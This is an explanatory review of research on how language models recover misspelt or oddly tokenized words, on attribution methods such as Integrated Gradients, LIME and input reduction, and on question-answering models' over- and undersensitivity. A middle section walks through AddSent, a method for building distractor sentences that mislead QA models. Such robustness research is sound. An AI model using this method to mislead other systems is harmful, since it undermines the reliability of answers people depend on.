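A model passes the vectors from its table through dozens of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward step, which changes each token's vector separately. Several experiments show that these layers can rebuild a word from its pieces, which may help explain why language models answer most misspelt questions correctly.

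Kaplan and colleagues took words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They gave the model each split word after the 100 tokens that preceded it in the original text. After each layer, they compared the vector at the word's last piece, where the model has first read the whole word, with every vector in the model's input table. If the closest vector in the table was the one for "cats", they counted the word as recovered. The model recovered few words in the first layers and more than 80% by layer 15 of 32. It recovered 93.2% of the words in at least one layer.

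The model seems to join the pieces of a word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends much more to the earlier pieces than an ordinary word does to the word before it. This attention then drops by up to 90%, and the feedforward steps add a vector for the whole word. To test whether these additions matter, Kaplan and colleagues cut words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feedforward updates that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of the layers. The recovery rate fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of updates at random had almost no effect.

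They also tried this on simple questions. The model completed "The capital of ... is" correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was whole and 88% of the time when it was cut in two. Removing random updates lowered the 88% to 74%, and removing the updates that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model therefore uses the rebuilt word to find its answer.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave models multiple-choice questions one letter at a time, without spaces between words. They counted a word as recovered if its token was among the five closest matches at any position in the question. On easy school science questions, Gemma 2 9B recovered up to 96.8% of the words and lost 3.5 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered up to 69.9% and lost 35.8 points.

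Yang and colleagues then removed the recovered words from the models' vectors. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal started in the early layers and hardly changed when it started late, presumably because the model had already used the words. The models recovered fewer words when the letters of a word were prevented from attending to one another in the first five layers.

The number of recovered words does not predict accuracy across model families, though. Qwen2.5 7B recovered at most 53.8% of the words, fewer than Llama, and lost only 2.3 points. Yang and colleagues think early recovery matters most. Within the Qwen family, models that recovered more words in the early layers also lost less accuracy, but these were the larger models, which may be better for other reasons too.

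These experiments all used language models that read from left to right, so they do not show whether BERT, which reads in both directions and is much smaller, rebuilds "inspire" from "ins", "##pi" and "##rd".

### Different pieces and different letters

A typo usually changes both a word's letters and how the word is split into tokens, the pieces of text a model receives. Researchers can test the effect of the split alone by keeping the spelling the same and splitting the word differently. Jain, Day and Can call this retokenization in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026). For example, they replace the token "probable" with "prob" and "able".

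Cutting a text into different pieces does some harm even when the spelling is correct, and how much depends on the model. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut all the text in 20 benchmarks at random. On average, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal score, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 7B kept 73.1%. Llama lost 19.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, but 0.6 on DROP, whose questions about passages often require counting or arithmetic. The models generally did better when they wrote out an answer than when they chose an option. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer can rely increasingly on its own words, which it cuts in the normal way. A question with one typo has only one unusual cut, so the change in pieces probably does less harm there than in these tests.

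Zheng and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B can usually recognise a correctly spelt word that has been split into tokens in an unusual way, but can barely tell it from a misspelt one. When they asked the model to repeat such a word, it gave the right word 92.0% of the time. When they showed it one of these words alongside a misspelt word and asked which was misspelt, it was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

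Jain and colleagues compared the effects of new pieces and new letters, mainly in OLMo-2 7B. For new letters, they replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key or doubled it. They first measured how far each change moved the vector of the prompt's last token. During training, this shift settled down for both kinds of change in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew.

They then tested retokenization alone by giving the model the same Wikipedia passage twice, first split into random pieces and then into the usual tokens. Without the first copy, the model's average uncertainty about each token of the passage was about 2.5 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 8%. With it, the uncertainty fell to about 0.06 nats, or a probability of about 94%. The model had therefore recognised the text almost perfectly despite the random split. They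 did not run this test with typos.

Finally, Jain and colleagues compared typos with retokenization, which splits the text into unusual pieces, on 164 programming tasks. The model solved more tasks with typos than with retokenization. The typos also changed the pieces, so this result doesn't show that wrong letters do less harm than wrong pieces. The changes differed in size too, because the typos altered one letter per chosen token and only in the English description, while retokenization could break up any part of the task and made the prompts longer. The researchers also point out that typos can change the meaning of a task, which makes their effects harder to interpret.

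Kaplan and colleagues repeated their recovery test on Llama 2 7B with typos, made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting one or inserting one. Like the random cuts, the typos broke each word into two to five pieces.

| Change to the word | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same letters, different pieces | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Different letters and different pieces | about 40% | 66% |

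The model failed to recover about 7% of words when they were only split into different pieces, and 34% when they contained typos. Most of the failures with typos therefore seem to come from the wrong letters. The two sets of words differed slightly, since the typo test left out four-letter words. The figures are also for a 2023 model, and the newer Llama 3 8B recovered more misspelt words. Failing to recover a word does not always lead to a wrong answer, because the rest of the question may be enough.

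### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a model that deal with typos. They asked ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to name a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, so every model started at 100%. They then put a random letter or digit into the most important token of the definition, for example turning "young" into "youneg". This lowered accuracy to 69% for the smallest Llama model and to 86–96% for the other nine.

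A neuron here is one of the numbers that a feedforward step computes. To find those that respond to wrong letters, and not merely to different pieces, Tsuji and colleagues needed a control like the ones above. They made a third version of each definition with the correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelt version, for example "y" and "oung" to match "you" and "neg". They then scored each neuron $n$ by

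$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}}, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

where $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation on each version. A high score means that the neuron responds more strongly to typos than to either correctly spelt version. The researchers called the top 0.5% typo neurons. In the larger Gemma models, most of these were in the early layers, while the Llama and Qwen models had many in the late layers. All the models had many in the middle layers, where, according to earlier research, models combine information from the wider context.

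Switching these neurons off in Gemma 2 2B lowered accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelt definitions, and from 100% to 84% on correct ones. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed both figures by at most two points. Accuracy fell further on misspelt definitions than on correct ones in only three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that typo neurons probably also help with grammar and word structure in general. If so, models may repair typos with the same mechanisms they use to process ordinary words.

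The evidence for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, is weaker. Tsuji and colleagues selected the 1.5% of heads whose attention changed most when a definition contained a typo. These heads mostly spread their attention more widely, which suggests the model draws on more of the sentence. But in Gemma 2 27B, switching them off lowered accuracy on misspelt definitions to 67%, while switching off random heads lowered it further, to 33%. The selected heads clearly mattered more than random ones only in the smallest Gemma model and two Qwen models.

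The method also cannot distinguish parts of the model that repair a typo from parts that the typo disrupts, as Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge. For example, they found one head in Gemma 2 9B that normally detects sentence boundaries, and the typo seemed to disrupt it. To look for repair more directly, they compared 100 misspelt definitions that the Gemma models answered correctly with 100 that they did not. The correct answers were associated with more active typo neurons in the early middle layers, which is consistent with the model using context to restore the word. However, the researchers ran each experiment only once.

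### Words that models fail to recover

Rare words and names are difficult even when they are spelt correctly, because the tokenizer cuts them into several pieces and the model may have no stored word to rebuild from those pieces. Kaplan and colleagues fed the rebuilt vectors of such words back into Llama 2 7B and prompted it to repeat the words. For 22.6% of them, it failed with the vectors from every layer. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's vectors to separate real words from nonsense. Its mistakes were often rare or complex words, such as "Unitarianism", which it classed as gibberish. A typo in a rare word or name breaks up something the model could barely assemble when it was spelt correctly. In reading comprehension, the model may still match some of the pieces to the name in the passage, but a model that answers from memory has no passage to use.

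Short words are usually the easiest to rebuild when their letters are correct. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B, given one letter at a time, recovered 86% of two-letter tokens and 39% of those with five letters or more. But one wrong letter removes a larger part of a short word. "Empirw" could hardly be anything but "empire", whereas "wat" could be "war", "way", "was" or "what". Kaplan and colleagues used only words of more than four letters in their typo test, so the 66% recovery rate may be too high for short words.

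A typo in a short word is also more likely to produce another real word. If someone types "Where did the Normans come form?", the tokenizer finds "form" on its list and returns it whole. The model receives an ordinary vector for the wrong word, with no unusual pieces that might indicate a mistake. A spelling checker that compares each word with a dictionary would also miss the mistake. Only the other words in the question show that "form" should be "from". They are probably enough here, because the question has only one sensible reading.

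Typos in longer words can cause more trouble. Swapping two neighbouring letters turns "martial" into "marital", so a question about the Normans' martial traditions becomes one about their marriages. A model that answers the new question has read it correctly, and a person might give the same answer.

Such errors occur in real questions, for example "if" for "of" and "its" for "it's" on Yahoo! Answers. Tran's test with commonly confused words suggests that these errors change some answers but barely affect overall accuracy.

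## Finding the question words that an answer depends on

Whether a typo changes an answer depends partly on how much the model uses the misspelt word. If a model gets the answer "32" from "many" and "provinces" alone, a typo in "contain" should have little effect. Researchers estimate this with attribution, which scores each word of the question by its contribution to the answer.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one word at a time and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. It misses words that can stand in for each other. Suppose either "many" or "provinces" is enough for the model to find "32". Removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero, although the model needs at least one of them. Integrated Gradients, LIME and input reduction do not rely on a single removal.

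### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients gradually turns an empty question into the real one and measures how much each word raises the probability of the answer along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it for neural networks in general, and *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied it to question answering. The empty question in the 2018 paper consists of padding, the filler that brings short questions up to a standard length. The paper leaves the passage unchanged, so the attributions cover only the question.

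Let $x$ be all the numbers in the question's word vectors, $x'$ the corresponding numbers for the empty question, and $F(x)$ the probability of the model's answer. The attribution of the *i*-th number is

$$\text{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The fraction is the gradient, which measures how fast the probability rises as the *i*-th number increases. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the empty question to the real one, so the integral is the average gradient along that line. Multiplying this average by the number's total change gives the number's contribution. A word's attribution is the sum of the contributions of all the numbers in its vector, and it is negative if the word lowers the probability.

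The gradient at the real question alone can be misleading, because the probability barely changes once the model is nearly certain. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that the input has no effect. Between 0 and 2, however, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the function's total increase.

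This holds in general. The attributions always add up to the change in probability between the empty question and the real one:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x, x') = F(x) - F(x')$$

Suppose a model gives "32" a probability of 0.90 for the Ottoman question and 0.15 for an empty question. The attributions add up to the difference, 0.75. "Many" might get 0.35, "provinces" 0.30 and the other ten words 0.10 in total. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line, and if the attributions' total is far from the change in probability, it needs more points.

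These properties do not guarantee that a word's attribution equals the effect of removing it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, although setting either input to 0 would lower the result to 0. A word with an attribution of zero may therefore still be necessary for the answer. Another method, from economics, splits the credit equally between the two inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the methods somewhat subjective.

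They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Other researchers later found counterexamples to this argument. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of conditions, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies among a class of methods.

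### LIME

Integrated Gradients needs access to the inside of a model. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs only its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier by imitating it with a much simpler model around one input. For a question, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the question, often thousands, and remove a random selection of words from each.
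2. Give each copy to the model and record the probability of the original answer.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the full question count more.
4. Fit a linear model, which predicts the probability by adding up one number for each word still present. These numbers are the attributions.

If $z$ is a copy of the question, $f(z)$ the probability from the real model and $g(z)$ the prediction of the linear one, the fitting step minimises

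$$\sum_z \pi(z) \left(f(z) - g(z)\right)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $D(z)$ is the distance between the copy and the full question, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The method also limits how many words can have a nonzero number, so a person can read the result.

As a small example, suppose that only "many" and "provinces" can be removed and that all copies count equally. The model gives "32" a probability of 0.90 with both words, 0.60 without "provinces", 0.50 without "many" and 0.10 without either. The best linear model starts at 0.125 and adds 0.45 for "many" and 0.35 for "provinces". Each of its four predictions is off by 0.025.

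The fit is worse if either word is enough on its own. If the probability is 0.90 with either word or both and 0.10 with neither, the linear model predicts 0.30 with neither word and adds 0.40 for each. These weights are more informative than the two zeros from leave-one-out, but the model predicts an impossible probability of 1.10 for the full question. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear model may not be able to approximate a strongly non-linear one. They suggest measuring how well it fits the copies and reporting this with the attributions.

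LIME can expose a model that gives right answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. One of the most important words for its predictions was "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

### Sentences that mislead a model

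A useful attribution should predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested this with the misleading sentences of Jia and Liang, whose program AddSent builds a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but does not answer it:

1. The program replaces nouns and adjectives in the question with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
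2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It uses about 50 rules to turn the new question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five paid workers each correct the statement, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or that really answers the question.

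AddSent tries each remaining version at the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A version of BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway", but after AddSent added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

Adding a sentence to the passage lowered the average F1 of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4 on 1,000 SQuAD questions. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from counting only the worst of several attempts at each question, since people sometimes make mistakes anyway. When a single added sentence was chosen at random, people scored 89.2. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely answered incorrectly, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

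Some of the results suggest that the models mostly matched words from the question. Jia and Liang also added ungrammatical strings of ten words, chosen by a search program. Choosing from common words and the words of the question, the program lowered the average F1 of the four models from 75.7 to 6.7. With common words alone, it lowered F1 to 46.1. AddSent also fooled the models less often on short questions. After one word is changed, a short question shares few words with the added sentence, while a long question still shares many.

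Training on such sentences did not fix the problem. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with them, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they used different false answers and put the added sentence at the start of the passage, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar false answers.

Mudrakarta and colleagues computed attributions for QANet on the original passages. They then took 1,000 cases from AddSent that the model had answered correctly before the program added a sentence. The added sentence misled the model in 508 of them. The attack failed in 63% of the cases where the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective with a high attribution, and in 40% of the others. These percentages imply about 400 cases of the first kind and 600 of the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

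The attributions therefore helped show which words the model's answers depended on. For example, "Australia" had a high attribution for QANet in a question about where the state of Victoria's economy ranks in Australia. A sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not mislead the model, but one about Adelaide's rank in Australia did. In a question about whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV, "Super" had a low attribution, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" still changed the answer.

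Word overlap alone could explain part of the difference in this comparison, because sentences that lack an important noun may also share fewer words with the question overall. Mudrakarta and colleagues also repaired some failed attacks by restoring the important noun, but in three of the five examples they print, they moved the sentence to the start of the passage as well.

They found similar weaknesses in other question-answering models. A model that answers questions about images fell from 61.1% to 19% accuracy when it had to withstand three empty phrases, such as "in not a lot of words", at the start of the question. A model that answers questions about tables fell from 33.5% to 3.3% with four such phrases before or after the question.

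### Questions cut down to one word

Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018), in *How much should you ask?*, wanted to know whether a model trained on full questions could also answer keyword queries like those typed into a search engine. They used DrQA and adapted LIME by treating every word of the passage as a possible answer. They computed each question word's importance for the first word of the correct answer, then removed the words one by one, starting with the least important. They called the shortest question that still got the right answer the "root question".

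Among 800 questions that DrQA had answered correctly, the root question was a single word in 32% of cases and seven words or more in 10%. About half of the root questions contained a question word such as "who" or "what". For one passage, DrQA answered "sedimentary" to the original question, "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?", and gave the same answer to "type of rock Grand Canyon" and to "type".

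Basaj and colleagues conclude that the model ignores grammar and recognises specific words. They also offer a simpler explanation for results like the Grand Canyon one. SQuAD passages are short and cover a single topic, so a passage about the rocks of the Grand Canyon probably mentions only one "type". A model that had learned what people usually ask about such a passage might find the answer with almost any question. They do not report how often DrQA correctly answers an empty question or a random word.

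They also judged answers leniently, counting an answer as right if it contained at least one word of the reference answer. When the reference was "impediments and difficulties", they accepted an answer that continued for another nine words. The answer may therefore have changed considerably in some of the 32%.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a stricter test, which they called input reduction. They define the importance of a word $x_i$ as the fall in the probability of the model's original answer $y$ when that word is missing:

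$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x$ is the current question and $x_{-i}$ the same question without the word. This is leave-one-out, but Feng and colleagues repeat it as the question gets shorter:

1. Compute the importance of every word in the current question.
2. Remove the least important word.
3. If the model still picks exactly the same span, return to step 1. If the answer changes, put the word back and stop.

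Computing each word's importance directly would take one run of the model per word, so they estimated it from the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Gradients can also be used to find the words where a typo would do the most harm. To find the shortest possible question, they followed several orders of removal at once, choosing at each step from up to five of the least important words.

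They too used DrQA on SQuAD. Here is one of their examples, with the probabilities the model gives to the start and end of its answer. According to the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University.

| Question | Start | End | Removed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
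| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

The model answers "Stanford University" every time. The program removes "Broncos" first, although it is the only word that identifies the team. The probabilities hardly change until the program removes "Where". This may be because the passage uses the verb "practiced" only for the Broncos, so "Where" and "practice" may be enough to lead the model to Stanford University. A model that doesn't need the team's name might also overlook a reversed verb.

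With the wider search, the reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words. Feng and colleagues tested whether people could still understand them, using 200 questions that the model had answered correctly. They gave the full questions to one group of paid workers and the reduced ones to another. The workers' F1 was 80.58 on the full questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones. The researchers also showed workers each original question with two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words removed at random. The workers preferred the version from input reduction 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

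The importance of a word can also change suddenly as the program removes words. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after the program removed only one other word. Attributions calculated only for the full question would not have shown this.

### Confident answers to meaningless questions

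These results may not mean that a model uses only one or two words of a normal question, because a question such as "did" is unlike anything in SQuAD. The model was trained only on full questions with an answer in the passage, and it was rewarded for giving the right span a high probability, never for being unsure. The probabilities of all the possible starting points must also add up to 1, so the model cannot signal that a question makes no sense. Its confident answers may therefore show poor calibration, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often it is right.

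Feng and colleagues themselves see overconfidence as the main cause. To test a remedy, they trained the models further on two kinds of input. On full questions the model still had to give the right answer, and on reduced questions it had to be as uncertain as possible. The further training maximised

$$\sum_{(x, y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\left(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\right)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ stands for a reduced question, $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals, and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all the answers. They then ran input reduction again on the new model.

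| DrQA on SQuAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on full questions | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| Average length of reduced questions (words) | 2.27 | 4.97 |
| People's F1 on reduced questions | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| Workers who preferred them to random cuts (%) | 53.70 | 62.75 |

For example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" had shrunk to "did", and the model's confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. After the further training, the question shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", and the confidence was 0.52. Longer questions are easier to understand, which must account for some of the rise in people's scores. But the shortened questions also improved compared with random cuts of the same length, so the remaining words were better chosen. Training the model to be uncertain on randomly shortened questions had no such effect.

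The model answered full questions as well as before, but it now needed more than twice as many words to keep its answer. This suggests that poor calibration caused much of the extreme shortening. It did not cause all of it, since people still scored about 29 points lower on the new reduced questions than on the full ones.

Another objection is that a model may use a word even if it can do without it. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, use the term "hindsight bias" for the mistake of assuming otherwise. They trained a small model to decide whether a list of digits contained more 8s than 1s, and it was right over 99% of the time. When they searched for the smallest part of the list that led to the same decision, they always found a single digit, such as one 8. The model must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right so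 often. One 8 was enough only because a list of one 8 also contains more 8s than 1s.

De Cao and colleagues then tried the Broncos question on a large BERT model, searching for the smallest part of the question and passage together that preserved the answer. Only the answer was left, because a model given nothing but "Stanford University" has little else to choose. They also trained small classifiers to predict, from the model's vectors after each layer, which words it could drop without changing the answer. By this measure, the model kept the words of the question, "practice" in both sentences and the names of all the possible places. It took between 13 and 16 of its 24 layers to discard "Santa Clara Marriott", the hotel where the Broncos stayed. This shows how much a search for the shortest input can leave out, but not that DrQA used "Broncos", because BERT is a different model.

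Results from shortened questions still help predict what happens when people type only keywords. Someone who types "type" into DrQA would get "sedimentary". Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when one trained model's confidence changes after words are removed, the removal undoubtedly caused the change. The difficulty is in interpreting the result, because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its training data.

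Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a model that judges whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a special token that stands for a hidden word. The model never saw that token alone during training for this task, so its response depends largely on chance factors such as its random initial weights, which therefore also affect the word's measured importance.

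Hase and colleagues' solution resembles that of Feng and colleagues, but it teaches the model to answer from shortened texts instead of being uncertain about them. They added a copy of every training example with at least half of its words removed and kept the correct label. Averaged over six datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points. On texts with many words missing, it improved accuracy by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how good attributions appeared to be, because it was often easier to find a few words whose removal made the model's confidence collapse after standard training than after this training. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort measures of attribution quality that rely on removing words.

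### How far to trust attributions

Hase and colleagues also compared attribution methods on BERT models, partly by removing the words each method rated most important and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, confidence fell 16.8 points for Integrated Gradients and 52.0 for LIME. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one gave a fall of 55.8 points, and a more systematic search gave 72.8. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per text.

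The experiment shows that the words with the highest attributions are often not the ones whose removal affects the model most. It does not show that Integrated Gradients is worse than guessing, because the random search tests each set of words with the same measure that decides the ranking, while Integrated Gradients produces one list without using that measure. The experiment also removed words only from the passages, so it gives no direct evidence about question words.

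De Cao and colleagues found no clear pattern in Integrated Gradients' attributions for the Broncos question on BERT. They suspect the cause is their baseline, a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues had acknowledged that such a vector corresponds to no real text, but reported that it worked well. They reasoned that training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words towards zero.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested eight attribution methods on the large language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The tasks included judging film reviews and answering yes/no questions. They blanked out words at random, with a probability that depended on each word's attribution score, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Earlier tests of this kind were unfair because methods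 that give higher scores on average keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same share of words.

After this correction, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the models need the surrounding words to do the task at all or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. When they removed the words with high attributions, Integrated Gradients beat random scores on one of the two models and equalled them on the other. They computed it with 16 points along the line, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues had found sufficient, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

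Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace such problems to ordinary training, which never teaches a language model what a missing word means. As a result, neither blanking out words nor following gradients is sure to give a valid attribution. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring hidden words in text, so a question with a hidden word is a normal input for it. They report that it scores within about 10% of similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. They work for Guide Labs, which developed the model, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But their argument agrees with the experiments of Hase and colleagues, in which models trained on incomplete texts handled missing words much better.

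## When the question changes meaning and the answer stays the same

Users want a model to ignore typos but notice when a question's meaning changes. DrQA still named the Broncos' practice site after input reduction removed the word "Broncos" from the question, which suggests that models ignore too much. But nobody would write such a shortened question, and it is unclear what a good model should do with it. Complete questions with a new meaning are a fairer test of overstability, because a person can judge whether the old answer still fits.

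### Questions with the verb reversed

In *Does it care what you asked?*, Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues (2018) changed the verbs in the questions of the SQuAD development set and tested DrQA on the altered questions. They replaced verbs with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For example, "participate" became "drop out" in a question about how many teams participate in a basketball tournament. They also negated auxiliaries, turning "does" into "doesn't". When WordNet had no antonym, they used a random verb, whether or not it made sense.

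DrQA kept its answer in 90.5% of cases. Answers with trivial differences, such as "18th" and "18th overall", counted as the same. DrQA's mean confidence was 0.61 on the original questions and 0.60 on the changed ones.

The figure probably makes the fault look somewhat worse than it is. DrQA was trained on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, so it had no way to decline to answer. If a passage names only one museum, a model asked "Which art museum doesn't Notre Dame administer?" has no better span to choose. Replacing a verb with a random one can also produce nonsense that a person would take for a mistake and answer as before. The researchers did not report separate results for antonyms, negated auxiliaries and random verbs, so the share of questions with a clear new meaning is unknown.

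They looked for the cause in DrQA's attention. The model sums up a question in one vector $q$, a weighted average of the vectors $q_j$ of its words:

$$q = \sum_j b_j q_j, \qquad b_j = \frac{e^{w \cdot q_j}}{\sum_k e^{w \cdot q_k}}$$

Here $w$ is a vector that the model learns in training, and $b_j$ is the weight of the *j*-th word. Nouns had an average attention score of 5.43 and verbs 2.32, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned to devalue verbs. Their own breakdown weakens this conclusion, because auxiliaries such as "did" scored 0.63, while all other verbs scored 4.16, about four fifths of the score of ordinary nouns (5.21).

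A word's attention score does not prove that the word influenced the answer. The published scores are averages of absolute values, and they are too large to be the weights $b_j$, which never exceed 1. They are presumably the raw scores $w \cdot q_j$. If so, a word with a score of −5 gets almost no weight but looks as important as a word with a score of 5. A word also contributes its weight times its vector, so even a heavily weighted word has little effect if the start and end scores barely depend on its vector. DrQA's recurrent layers process the whole question before the model computes the weights, so the vector for a noun can already contain information about the verb.

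*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes such an indirect route in the language model Gemma 3 12B. The researchers compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and swapped the signals between groups of words in one version with those in the other. Swapping the direct signal from "not" to the last token, where the model forms its answer, had little effect. "Not" mainly changed the vectors for "the capital of" in the early layers, and these words passed the change on to the last token in the middle layers. Looking only at the last token's attention to "not" would therefore underestimate the word's influence.

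Replacing a verb and checking the answer therefore gives better evidence than the attention scores do. But the researchers did not replace nouns in the same way, so their experiment does not show how much more DrQA relies on nouns than on verbs.

### True synonyms and nearby words

In a second experiment, reported in *Are you tough enough?*, Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek (2018) used LIME to find the most important word in each question and then replaced it. In "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?", for example, they replaced "people" with a true synonym ("citizens"), the word with the closest GloVe vector ("those"), or a random word. People checked and corrected the synonyms. They tested each kind of replacement on 500 questions that the models had answered correctly in their original form. The table shows the share that the models still answered correctly.

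| Model | Synonym | Nearest word vector | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| BiDAF | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| QANet | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

A model that understood the questions would do best on the synonyms, which keep the meaning. All three did better with the nearest word, although this often changes the meaning. Opposites often appear in similar contexts, so their GloVe vectors can be close. For example, "down" is the closest word to "up". The researchers counted an antonym or another serious change of meaning in 37% of the nearest-word questions. DrQA kept its answer on 63% of these, and its overall score of 0.69 implies that it kept its answer on about 72% of the rest. A serious change of meaning therefore made it only slightly more likely to change its answer, and the distance between word vectors mattered much more.

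However, the gap between synonyms and nearest words is small. With 500 questions in each set, DrQA's 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, and QANet's difference is only 2 points. The drop of 17 to 21 points from synonyms to random words is much more certain, and it shows that these models do not completely ignore their most important word.

The researchers then tried to make DrQA less dependent on single words by adding two or three copies of each training question, each with one random word missing. With three copies, DrQA became less oversensitive. Its score on synonyms rose from 0.64 to 0.70, and its scores on ordinary SQuAD questions barely changed. But it also became more overstable. Its score on nearest words rose even more, from 0.69 to 0.77, and it kept its answer on 70% of the questions with a serious change of meaning, up from 63%. This is to be expected,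 because the training teaches the model that the answer stays the same whichever word is missing, including the word that determines what the question is about.

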